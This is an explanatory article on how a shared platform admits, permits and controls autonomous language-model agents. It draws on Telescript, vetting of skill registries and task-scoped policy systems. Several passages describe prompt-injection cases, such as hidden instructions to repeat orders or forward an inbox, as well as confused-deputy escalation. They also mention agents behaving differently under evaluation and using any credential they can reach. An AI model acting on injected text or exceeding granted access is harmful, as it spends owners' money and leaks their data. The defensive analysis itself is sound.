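# Access control, monitoring and automated corrective action for autonomous agents on a shared platform

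## The shared platform, the agents it hosts and what can go wrong

An autonomous software agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. Today a language model usually makes these choices. It reads the state of the task, picks a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and picks again. A hosting platform is a shared system of machines, networks, tools and policies on which many people's agents run side by side. The operator is the organisation that runs the platform and sets its rules. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that the agent runs for and that is responsible for it.

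The operator did not write most of the agents on its platform and often knows little about their owners, yet all the agents share the same processors and network. The operator therefore needs rules about what each agent may do (access control), a way to notice when an agent misbehaves (monitoring), and ways to slow, isolate or stop an agent without waiting for a person (automated corrective action).

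These problems are older than language models. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined an agent as a program that can exercise a person's or an organisation's authority, work autonomously toward a goal, and meet and interact with other agents. Authority matters most here because an agent buys, signs and logs in on somebody's behalf. Its mistakes can cost that person money, and in principle somebody can always be held to account.

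### Google's Managed Agents API

On 19 May 2026, Google opened a preview of a service of this kind to outside developers. *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* (Çevik and Schmid, 2026) describes how a single call starts an agent in a Linux environment on Google's machines. Google is the operator, and the developer or company that makes the calls is the owner. The owner writes the agent's instructions and skills in text files and does not have to build the underlying infrastructure. The version for companies has two interfaces, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview*. The owner uses the Agents API to create an agent, attach data and list the network addresses the agent may reach, and the Interactions API to give it work and receive the results. The agent combines a Gemini model, the owner's instructions and a harness, which is the program that passes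 the model's choices to the tools and returns the results to the model.

Each agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the code inside it can access. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, the sandbox contains a command line and a tool for reading and writing files, keeps its files between interactions, and expires after seven days unless new work restarts that period. If the owner attaches stored files, the sandbox receives a credential (a secret or signed token that proves identity or carries a right to use a service) that gives access only to the directories the owner has named. Two agents can share a sandbox if the owner gives both the same environment identifier.

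An agent on the version for companies starts with no network access and no credentials. The version for developers who use the Gemini API directly gives the sandbox unrestricted outbound access unless the owner narrows it. Both are Google services that use the same harness, so the opposite defaults reflect a policy choice, not a technical limit.

The number of agents and the tokens they use are large enough to concern both operator and owner. Google estimates that a typical interaction uses 100,000 to 3 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that Google bills for. A customer can keep up to 1,000 managed agents. In July, *Gemini API Managed Agents* (Schmid and Cocirio, 2026) announced a cap on total tokens to stop runaway tasks and schedules that start an agent with nobody present. It also announced access for projects without active billing, so Google may be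 hosting an agent for someone who has never paid it.

The owner is also not always a single, visible party, because a company may resell access or build an application in which thousands of its own customers set the work. Since November, such intermediaries have been able to attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to direct calls to Google's Gemini and Veo models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google can then trace a violation to one person and need not act against the whole project.

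### From travelling programs to language-model agents

Users were sending programs to other people's computers as early as the 1960s, when they submitted jobs to a central machine from remote terminals. The mobile agents of the 1990s were programs that could suspend themselves on one host, travel across the network with their state, and resume on another. General Magic built Telescript, the first commercial system for them. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) argued that agents could reduce network traffic, using the example of a user deleting *n* old files from a file server. With remote commands, the user's computer must send or receive 2(*n* + 1) messages, two for the list of files and two for each deletion, whereas an agent needs one message to travel to the server and can do the rest there. White also saw a commercial advantage in agents installing themselves, because customers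 of a public online service could not persuade its provider to install their software.

Hosting agents creates a problem for the provider, because its servers run strangers' programs. Telescript addressed this with what White calls authorities and permits. An agent's authority was the person or organisation it represented, which the agent could neither hide nor falsify. A region of the network refused entry to any agent whose authority the sending region could not prove. A permit allowed an agent to execute certain instructions and use set amounts of a resource, such as a lifetime in seconds or a size in bytes. The agent's owner, the place it visited and the surrounding region each issued a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. If they set lifetimes of 600, 300 and 900 seconds, for instance, the agent had 300 seconds. The system blocked an agent that attempted a forbidden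 instruction and destroyed one that exceeded its quota.

*Info on Telescript* (Johnson, 1994) relays another writer's summary, which calls secure permits crucial because without them agents might clone themselves until the host crashed. In *Mobile agent security and Telescript*, General Magic engineers Tardo and Valente (1996) considered Telescript's protection sufficient for a first generation of applications under certain operating restrictions. Their ultimate goal was to safely host "arbitrary, previously unseen programs".

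Telescript failed commercially, but other systems followed. IBM's laboratory in Tokyo developed Aglets, a Java system that moved a program's code and the values of its variables, but not the point execution had reached. Telecom Italia released JADE as free software in 2000. On each JADE platform, only one management agent could create and destroy the others. Mobile agents never became common, and Jansen and Karygiannis named security concerns among the main obstacles. NIST withdrew their report in 2018 because the environment had become "significantly more complex" than the one the report covers.

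Language-model agents raised the old question again in 2025 and 2026. Google released its first managed agent, a research assistant, in December 2025, and by May 2026 Mint Security, a consultancy, was comparing the security boundaries of hosted agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The owner of such an agent sends instructions, data and credentials to the host, and the agent mostly stays there instead of moving between machines. This removes some of the older difficulties. Jansen (2000), in *Countermeasures for Mobile Agent Security*, judged that mobile agents typically face more severe threats than static ones, and an agent that visits several hosts takes on a new risk at each.

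Hosting agents has become harder in one respect. A Telescript agent followed a fixed program, which the platform's operator could in principle inspect before it ran. A language-model agent's next action depends on whatever text it has just read, so the operator learns less by inspecting the agent beforehand.

Platform operators have also begun to offer control over agents running on machines they don't own. In November 2026 Google Cloud offered a limited preview of a gateway for agents that keep running on other companies' clouds. The gateway gives the agents a verifiable identity and routes their traffic through proxies that enforce the policies of Google Cloud's customers.

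### Who can come to harm

Jansen and Karygiannis sorted threats by attacker and target: an agent against the platform, an agent against another agent, the platform against an agent, and outside parties against the platform. Their concern was the security of the agent system. Sorting threats by victim can also cover two groups for which their scheme has no separate category: owners harmed by their own agents and bystanders on the internet.

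An agent can harm the host by using so much computing power that the platform slows or stops, by reading data that an earlier program left in temporary storage, or by posing as another agent to obtain services it has no right to. Harm to the host also affects the other agents on the platform, since they all depend on it. Agents can also harm one another directly, for example by pretending to be a known vendor to collect card numbers, or by feeding competitors false information. Jansen and Karygiannis observe that on a platform that charges by processor cycle, a flood of messages costs the recipient money even if it discards them all.

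An agent's actions can harm its own owner. White noted that an errant agent threatens the authority it represents as well as the place and region that host it. The owner's loss depends heavily on what the agent can do. Jansen and Karygiannis proposed dividing a purchase between a "window shopping" agent, which travels among vendors and only reads prices, and a second agent that stays on a trusted machine, completes the sale and signs for it. The owner can bear the loss of the window shopper, but an agent that can transfer money could do the owner much more harm.

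Outsiders are people and services beyond the platform, such as a website that an agent overloads with requests, a seller who ships goods to fill false orders, or a person whose private data an agent publishes. They have no contract with the operator and cannot adjust the platform's settings. NIST's class of outside parties covers them mainly as attackers, and as victims only when an agent or platform attacks another agent platform. The NIST report comes closer to addressing harm to outsiders when it mentions the liability of an administrator who fails to take due care against known denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service until nobody can use it.

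The host can also harm the agent's owner. It can read an agent's negotiating strategy, delay an order to a stock exchange, change "sell" to "buy", or end the agent without notice. Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no general way to detect malicious changes to an agent's state while it runs on a malicious host. Agents still depend heavily on their hosts. Aviatrix, which sells network security for these deployments, says in its brief *Validated Containment Architecture for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* that customers cannot see into Google's managed runtime. Schmalbach, a software developer, points out that an agent which works in the background and resumes later relies on Google to keep its state. Neither alleges abuse. An operator can also hurt an owner without malice, by mistakenly stopping a harmless agent halfway through its work, and every corrective measure carries that risk.

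### Four causes of the same behaviour

Telescript's designers wanted protection against what White called "ill-programmed or ill-intentioned agents". Bad programming and bad intent are two causes of harm, and language models have added two more. Telling the causes apart matters because a remedy for one can be useless or even harmful for another.

A bug is a fault in the agent's code or configuration. Jansen and Karygiannis pointed out that a programming error can exhaust a platform's resources just as a deliberate attack can. The owner wants the fault fixed as much as the operator does, so it makes sense for the operator to slow or pause the agent, keep its work and tell the owner everything. Google's token cap works this way. Schmid and Cocirio explain that when an agent reaches the limit, execution pauses, the files are kept and the owner can continue with a new budget.

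When an agent's owner is hostile, the agent is doing what the owner intended. Explaining in detail why the agent was stopped would teach the owner what to avoid next time. Stopping one agent also achieves little if the owner can start another a minute later, so the operator has to act against the owner's account and credentials.

A hijacked agent has an honest owner and sound code, but it has read something that redirected it. Language models receive web pages, mail and documents as text, the same form as their instructions, so an attacker can place instructions in that material. This technique is called prompt injection. Aviatrix lists it, along with compromised software packages, among the ways an agent can come to send data to an attacker. In the 1990s an attacker needed access to a trusted agent's code to subvert it, whereas a sentence on a web page may now be enough. The owner is a victim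 and needs help. The operator should cut the agent's connections, replace any credentials it held and find out which other agents read the same text.

Finally, an agent can take a step its owner never meant to allow because it helps finish the task, even with no attacker and no fault in the code. Google Cloud warns that an agent "may use any credential it has access to" to complete its task, and advises owners to supply only credentials whose full scope they are willing to grant. This is advice to customers and does not include data on how often agents do this. Restarting the agent is a poor remedy, since the same model with the same task and credentials may well take the same step again. Narrowing its permissions, or requiring a person's approval for that kind of step, addresses the cause.

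### Admit, grant, watch, respond, record

The operator makes decisions about each agent in a fixed order. It first decides whether to admit the agent, and on what terms. It then grants permissions, which are rules that allow a stated kind of action on a stated resource, and sets limits on what the agent may consume. While the agent runs, monitors watch its behaviour and raise alerts. If something looks wrong, the operator responds with anything from a warning to termination, which ends the agent's execution and withdraws its credentials. The operator also records what it did and why.

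Early decisions in this chain affect how much control is needed later. An agent in a sandbox without a network can hardly attack outsiders, so the operator has little reason to watch for such attacks. If the same agent has open access to the internet, the operator needs either to watch it closely or to have good grounds to trust its owner. Telescript relied on the early decisions. It checked authority at the border, fixed the permit, and destroyed whatever exceeded its quota, but did not judge whether behaviour within the quota was harmful. Jansen and Karygiannis also asked for a log containing at least the agent's name, the time and type of each event, and whether it succeeded. These entries record what an agent did, but not why the operator reacted as it did.

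Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification dated 17 May, assigns each agent to one of four privilege levels, based largely on a trust score. It also sets out permissions, rate limits, quarantine (temporary isolation of a suspect agent), a kill switch and a log that reveals tampering. It does not specify how to test an agent before admission or how a monitor should recognise misbehaviour.

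### An invented platform

Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 agents, each performing an average of 100 actions a day, such as web requests, commands, messages to other agents or payments. That is 1,000,000 actions a day, or about 12 a second. If a person needed one minute to check each action, checking one day's actions would take about 16,700 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 2,080 reviewers. Software therefore has to make nearly all the decisions, and people can review only the few cases it passes to them.

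One of the 10,000 agents is a new purchasing agent, also hypothetical. Its owner opened an account this morning and has no history on the platform. The agent will find office supplies, compare prices and place orders, so it needs access to suppliers' websites and a payment credential. It will read text written by strangers, deal with selling agents on the same platform and spend real money.

Suppose an agent sends one supplier the same order forty times. Its code may be misreading the confirmation and trying again. Its owner may be trying to tie up a competitor's stock with orders that nobody will pay for. The supplier's page may contain a hidden instruction for visiting agents to repeat their orders. Or the owner's limit for a single order may have been too low for the quantity required, so the agent split the purchase into forty parts. The list of requests is identical in all four cases.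 To tell them apart, the platform operator would need the page the agent read, its owner's instructions and the code that handles confirmations, and the operator may have to act before seeing any of them.

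## Deciding which agents to admit

An operator has the most leverage over an owner before the agent starts, because it can still refuse entry. The operator first establishes who the agent and its owner are. It then checks the agent's code and configuration, tests its behavior and confirms that the platform has spare capacity. Finally, it admits the agent, admits it on restricted terms or rejects it. Each check can detect only certain problems, so an agent that passes one can still be dangerous in ways that check doesn't cover.

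### Identifying the agent and its owner

Programs usually prove their identity with a pair of cryptographic keys. An agent keeps a private key, and the platform's registry holds the matching public key. When the agent connects, the platform sends it a random number. The agent signs the number with its private key, and the platform checks the signature with the public key. Only a holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, and nobody can reuse an old signature because the number is new each time.

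In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies recommend that developers give each agent a separate identity with its own keys or certificates. They say the organisation should keep a registry of trusted agents, refuse any agent or key missing from it, and regularly check the registry against the agents actually running. They also recommend using credentials that expire when a job is complete instead of passwords and keys that last indefinitely.

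Giving each agent its own key matters most when something goes wrong. If ten agents share a key, the operator cannot tell from the log which of them placed an order, and can stop a misbehaving agent only by cutting off all ten. Short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft, because someone who copies a token that lasts 15 minutes can use it for at most 15 minutes.

An operator can verify which agent made a request without knowing who was steering it. In an example invented by the agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because the right agent made every request. The agencies give no measurements of how much their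 recommendations reduce harm.

A shared platform must also identify each agent's owner, who may be a stranger. An email address is easy to replace and reveals little about them, whereas a company registration takes more effort to obtain and gives the operator, or a supplier with a complaint, someone to pursue.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed making some of this information available to others. Each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an ID, and anyone dealing with the instance could look up the information attached to that ID. They thought IDs would be most worthwhile for systems that can make financial transactions or contact real people. For example, a supplier could find out who is responsible for an agent before shipping its order.

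*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) proposes that each agent inside an organisation present a manifest, a signed file that contains its unique name, the issuer of its certificate, its permitted tools, its spending limits and an expiry date. In Larsson's example, the manifest of an invoice-handling agent lasts three months. The draft prohibits agents without a manifest from accessing production data and requires experimental agents to stay isolated from production systems. Larsson submitted it as an individual draft in April 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. No IETF working group had adopted the draft, which was due to expire on 5 October 2026.

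According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with plans that included a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation.

### Checking the code and configuration

A publisher can sign code as well as messages. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash. A valid signature proves who published the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest or careful.

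ClawHub is the public registry of add-ons, known as skills, for the open-source agent OpenClaw. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku devices that a known OpenClaw maintainer had published. The registry's automated review rated it suspicious because it could also take commands through channels that its documentation did not clearly disclose. Koc and colleagues consider the skill genuine. ClawHub had only proposed signing at the time, but a valid signature would have confirmed that the maintainer wrote the skill and would not have shown that the extra channels existed.

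Attestation is a hardware-signed report of what software is running on a machine. As the machine loads the software, a protected component computes a hash of each part. It then signs the hashes, together with a fresh random number from the platform, using a key that the hardware's manufacturer vouches for. The platform compares the hashes with those of versions it has approved. If the hardware is sound, a match shows that the machine is running an approved configuration. It does not show that the agent will behave well, so an agent with approved instructions to cheat suppliers would also pass.

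The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to prove that they are running "expected and unmodified code". For a language-model agent, this proof can cover the harness, the instructions and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). But many agents call a model that another company runs, and an attestation of the agent's own machine does not cover that company's servers. It also cannot cover web pages that the agent has not yet read.

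### Earlier attempts at stronger proof

Researchers in the 1990s wanted hosts to check an agent's behavior without trusting its author. The NIST report by Jansen and Karygiannis describes two techniques for this.

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory. The programmer attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the host checks the proof with a small, trusted program. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be hard. If somebody alters the code in transit, the host rejects it unless the proof still shows that it satisfies the policy. Necula and Lee demonstrated the method on packet filters, short programs that select network traffic.

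This works because the author can state the policy in logic and derive the program's possible behaviour from its instructions. An agent's author might still prove that its harness stays within its own memory. But the harness only carries out the actions the model outputs, and nobody knows how to derive those outputs from billions of weights for every text the model might read. A policy such as "Place only the orders that the owner would want" also has no formal statement to prove.

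Also in 1996, William Farmer, Joshua Guttman and Vipin Swarup proposed state appraisal for agents whose data a previous host might have altered. The agent's author and owner each supply a function that examines the agent's current state and calculates which permissions it should have. Suppose a shopping agent starts with £500. What it has spent and what it has left must always add up to that amount. If it arrives with £120 spent and £880 left, somebody has tampered with it, and the function can withhold every permission.

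A platform can still check a language-model agent's budget this way. But most of the state that guides such an agent is text: its instructions, its notes and the pages it has read. A planted sentence that tells the agent to repeat an order is as well-formed as a genuine instruction. Checking the text would require a rule that separates the two in every case, and such a rule would solve prompt injection.

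### Testing behaviour before entry

Nobody can prove how a language-model agent will behave, so the operator has to test it. The operator puts the agent in a sandbox with imitation services, gives it tasks and records what it does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sandbox tests before deployment and advise varying the tools, the timing and the presence of other agents.

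Even a good test can only put an upper limit on an agent's rate of harmful actions. Suppose an agent performs 300 independent test actions and none is harmful. If its true rate of harmful actions were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the operator cannot rule out a rate just below 1%. For an agent that takes 100 actions a day, that would mean almost one harmful action a day on average. To lower the limit to one harmful action a year, the operator would need about 110,000 test actions, all harmless.

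The calculation assumes that the agent will behave after admission as it did in the test. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that minor changes in wording can affect the results of existing evaluations. Koc and colleagues still consider running a skill in a sandbox the most accurate way to assess its risk, but hard to do for a whole registry.

### What vetting found in skill marketplaces

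The best evidence on vetting in 2026 comes from registries of skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. A skill is only a component, but the agent acts on it once the owner installs it, so deciding whether to list a skill in a registry is much like deciding whether to host an agent on a platform.

In February, the security company Koi reported auditing all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and finding 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). By 16 February the registry had passed 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. In *Technical Report*, published the same month, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined 3,984 skills for Snyk, another security company, and confirmed by hand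 that 76 were malicious. Eight of these were still available to install on the day of publication. The team did not have time to review everything its scanner had flagged, so the true number was probably higher.

Larger surveys followed. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covered 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one server and confirmed 157 as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills from seven registries. Its detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published ClawHub's own verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May.

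| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Researcher validated each finding |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Manual review of some flagged skills |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% | Confirmed after automated processing |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% | Manual review of flagged skills |
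| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | Registry's automated verdict |

The falling shares are poor evidence that ClawHub became safer. Koi did its count during a large campaign on one young registry, while two of the later surveys used other collections. Koc and colleagues looked only at the latest public versions, months after the first reports had identified skills for ClawHub to remove. The standard of proof also differs from row to row.

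ClawHub runs three scanners on each skill before publishing it. VirusTotal checks the skill's files against the findings of about seventy antivirus engines, a static analyser searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses the skill's instructions and the powers it requests. An automated reviewer, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then weighs the results with other information and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

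The scanners rarely agree. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. Of the 206 skills that the reviewer rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206, and for those the reviewer relied on their origin, metadata and moderation history. Koc and colleagues explain that each scanner inspects something different, so a registry that relied on only one would miss everything that scanner misses. They did not check the verdicts against human judgement, so their figures measure how often the scanners disagree but can't establish which is right.

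The surveys also found malicious skills that such checks missed. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that run or claim to run security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) analysed 131 confirmed malicious skills and classed 82 as hidden, meaning a harmless cover story concealed a harmful function. The most common goals were credential theft and malicious installers.

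Snyk's own scanner appears more reliable, but its detection rate was measured on malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had found by reviewing what the same scanner flagged. Its most serious category of alert caught 90 to 100% of these confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most used skills of another marketplace, skills.sh. That detection rate doesn't account for malicious skills the scanner missed altogether, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that the result holds only for their test set.

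They recommend that registries hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. In their sample, 534 skills had such a finding. If each review took ten minutes, one reviewer would need about 11 days to check them all. Reviewing the 25,504 skills that ClawHub rated suspicious would take about 530 days at the same pace. An operator that relies on human review therefore has to set narrow criteria for it, and will admit some harmful agents as a result.

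### Admitting an agent on restricted terms

When an agent's admission check gives an uncertain result, a platform can admit the agent at a low starting trust level instead of refusing it. This follows the recommendation of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to start agents with limited access and autonomy and widen both as the organisation learns how they behave.

Ruan proposes that the platform wrap each agent that stays on its provider's own servers in a proxy, called a Delegate Agent. The platform can then apply the same benchmarks and sandbox restrictions to outside agents as to its own. This is useful because the operator does not need to understand or trust the agent's inner workings. But the proxy can control only what passes through it, so the platform cannot see what the provider's servers do with data the agent has already received.

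Ruan supports the proposal with what he calls a "design-level case study" of an international financial settlement, in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Such a study describes how the parts should fit together but does not measure how often a shell would stop a harmful agent or obstruct a harmless one, so the idea remains untested.

Some wrappers do even less for safety. The wrapper in *TessIndex* (2026), an identity system for agents, translates an agent's health checks, tasks and prices into the formats of standard messaging and payment protocols without changing the agent's internal logic. This lets the agent work with other services, but it is no evidence that the agent can be trusted.

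### New identities, small owners and changing models

Banning an owner's account works only if the owner cannot return under another name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw people republish the same malicious skill under new author names, and found one party that had used a program to create more than 40 similar skills.

A large enough deposit would deter this. Suppose a hostile owner gains *g* from each new identity before the operator acts, and pays *c* to set it up. Returning is profitable as long as *g* is greater than *c*. If the operator also takes a deposit *D* and can prove abuse, and so keep the deposit, in a proportion *p* of cases, returning is no longer profitable once *c* + *pD* is at least *g*. With a gain of £200, a set-up cost of £1 and proof in half the cases, the deposit would have to be at least £398.

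Ruan proposes deposits on the same reasoning, and calls his argument a sketch, not a proof. The design in *AgentCity* (2026) applies sanctions and rewards to the human responsible for an agent, so that owners don't get a clean record by creating a new agent. This depends on knowing who the human is, and someone who can borrow or buy another person's identity can still return.

Measures of this kind favour large firms. A company can easily afford £398, but a student may not be able to, and a firm with a thousand agents can spread the cost of verification over all of them. A wrongful finding of abuse also hurts the student more. Admitting only popular items would be no fairer, because it would shut out every newcomer. The top 100 skills on skills.sh had no critical findings, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts.

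The better reply is to scale the requirements to what the agent could do. An agent with no network access and no payment credential can be admitted with little more than an email address, while one that spends money needs an identified owner and perhaps a deposit. Larsson's separate class for unverified agents takes this approach. It lets small owners run agents on the platform, though they must still meet the stricter requirements to run a purchasing agent.

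An agent may also change after it passes the checks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, relied on outside content that a reviewer could not verify. One skill, for the social network Moltbook, fetched new instructions from the site every few hours. Whoever ran the site could have redirected the agents of its 1.5 million users, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not report that anyone did. The problem predates language models. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills that found changes to the software behind a skill after its approval.

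The operator can record a hash of everything it approved and repeat the checks when the hash changes. If the model runs on another company's servers, the operator can require the owner to name a fixed version and report any replacement. Neither measure helps when the agent behaves differently because of something it has read. Admission should therefore expire, as Larsson's manifests do, and the operator still has to monitor the agent after admitting it.

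### Admitting the purchasing agent

The hypothetical purchasing agent's owner is new to the platform, so the operator asks for a company registration and a payment card in the same name and checks both. The operator then gives the agent its own key and issues tokens that expire after an hour.

The owner submits a harness, a page of instructions and three skills. The harness carries a valid signature from a known publisher. The scanners pass a skill for comparing prices but flag another because it handles a payment credential. A reviewer confirms that the documentation discloses this and that a purchasing agent needs it. The third skill downloads its instructions from an outside address each time it starts, so the operator refuses it until the owner supplies a copy whose instructions don't change.

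In the sandbox, the agent places 300 orders with imitation suppliers. Some of their pages load slowly, and others contain instructions for visiting agents to repeat their orders. The agent ignores these instructions, but it places four duplicate orders when confirmations arrive late. After the owner fixes the code, the agent places 300 new orders without duplicates. The operator still cannot rule out an error rate just below 1%, which at five orders a day would mean a faulty order about every 20 days.

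The platform has room for the agent, so the operator admits it on restricted terms. The agent may search and compare prices freely, but a person must approve each order. Admission expires after 90 days, or earlier if the model, instructions or skills change. The test exposed a bug that could have sent one supplier forty orders, but it could not show whether the owner means to tie up a competitor's stock, because an agent built to do that could have passed too. If the agent does tie up a competitor's stock, the operator at least has a registered company to hold responsible.

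## Permissions and the isolation that makes them binding

The operator admitted the purchasing agent on condition that a person approves each order. To enforce this condition, the operator needs a component outside the agent that can hold an order back, and must make sure the agent has no other way to place one. Writing the condition into the agent's instructions would not be enough, because the model might misread it, or text on a supplier's page might lead the model to ignore it.

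### One tool call from request to result

Suppose the agent has compared prices and is ready to order ten boxes of paper for £180. Its model produces only text, so it cannot place the order itself. Instead it outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, here the supplier, product, quantity and total. The harness passes the tool call to an enforcement point, a component that every such action must go through. The enforcement point sends the request and the agent's identity to a policy engine, which checks them against the rules and returns a decision to allow the order, deny it or ask a person.

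The enforcement point must ask the owner to approve this order. If the owner approves, the enforcement point adds the payment credential, sends the order to the supplier and returns the confirmation to the model. The agent never sees the credential. If the owner refuses, the model receives an error message and can choose another step.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, built a runtime in which the model proposes an action and the host application authorises it. They claim no formal guarantee of safety, but this arrangement makes the decision predictable, since software can compare an order's total with a limit and give the same answer every time.

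An instruction in the prompt does not make a permission binding. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that telling a model never to order without approval makes such an order less likely, but nothing stops the order if the model requests it anyway. A policy engine that the agent consults voluntarily has the same weakness, because the agent can skip the call.

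The policy engine can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues hold that where regulation requires guarantees, the enforcement point must block every action during such a failure. The invented platform handles a million actions a day, so each minute of outage would delay about 700 of them. Letting the agents continue unchecked would avoid the delay but give a hostile owner a reason to crash the engine.

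### Least privilege, default deny and delegation

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its work requires. Under default deny, the policy engine refuses any request that no rule allows. If the operator forgets to write a rule, the engine therefore blocks a harmless action, which somebody will complain about, rather than allowing a harmful one that nobody notices. Default deny does not produce least privilege by itself, because a rule can still allow too much, for example by letting an agent send any email to anyone.

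Microsoft applies least privilege in Entra, its identity service. An agent that needs to read one user's mailbox can request permission to read mail, and the user or an administrator can consent. Entra blocks agents from getting full control of all the user accounts in an organisation, even with an administrator's approval. This protects customers from granting too much access, but it also excludes any agent that has a real need for that control.

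How an agent holds its access also affects how closely it keeps to least privilege over time. In Microsoft 365, an agent can act on behalf of a user, as an application, or under its own user identity. Microsoft describes access on behalf of a user as short-lived and tied to the request, whereas an agent's own access persists and accumulates as people add the agent to Teams channels and shared documents. Unless somebody removes old access, the agent may still be able to read files from projects it finished months ago.

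Agents also hand work to other agents. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, a draft specification for checking agents' actions, requires that a child agent never get more than its parent:

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

Here C is the set of actions an agent may take. Each agent carries a signed token that lists its permissions and contains a hash of its parent's token. The platform can follow these hashes back to the original token and confirm that no step added a permission. The original token also sets the maximum length of the chain of tokens, and withdrawing any token cancels all its descendants. Telescript's overlapping permits used similar logic.

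The rule limits what the child can do itself, but not what it can persuade its parent to do. Suppose the purchasing agent starts a child without a payment credential to compare prices. The child reads a supplier's page with a hidden instruction and recommends ordering forty boxes at once. The parent, which is allowed to pay, may then place the order. Security engineers call a parent in this position a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority for somebody else's purpose. The policy engine should therefore check the parent's order as strictly as if the parent had read the page itself.

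### Rules about the action alone

The simplest rule looks only at who is asking and what kind of action it is. Kaptein and colleagues write it as a function of the agent *A* and the type *τ*\* of the action it proposes:

π(*A*, *τ*\*) = 0 if *τ*\* is in Allowed(*A*), and 1 otherwise

An auditor can read the list of allowed actions and know exactly what the agent can never do. For example, an agent without permission to send email cannot leak data by email, whatever it has read.

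The purchasing agent has to place orders, however, so its list of permitted actions includes ordering, and the platform can't use that list to judge a particular order. Many policy engines can also check the arguments, for example to refuse any order above £200. But an agent could still make a large purchase by splitting it into forty orders below that limit.

### Rules that follow the task

An action can be necessary for one task and suspicious in another. An agent asked to email Alice an update has to send a message, but an agent asked to summarise unread mail does not. Microsoft Research's *PAuth* criticises OAuth, the common standard by which a user lets one service act on another, for granting permissions that are too broad for agents working on specific tasks.

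*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes new rules for each task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model drafts the first rules from the owner's request and proposes changes after each tool result.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The language model therefore proposes to let the agent read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. After the lookup, it narrows the posting rule to allow messages only to that name.

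One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the language model follows that instruction, it will propose a rule that allows the agent to send email. Progent checks every proposed change independently of the model, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. In effect, the solver looks for a tool call that the new rules *P′* would allow and the old rules *P* would block. If none exists, *P′* ⊆ *P* and Progent applies the change automatically. A change that would allow new calls needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, because the set of allowed calls can only shrink unless somebody approves an expansion.

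Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of attacks on agents that use tools. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents remained about as useful as before on both benchmarks. However, each benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who has studied Progent may succeed more often.

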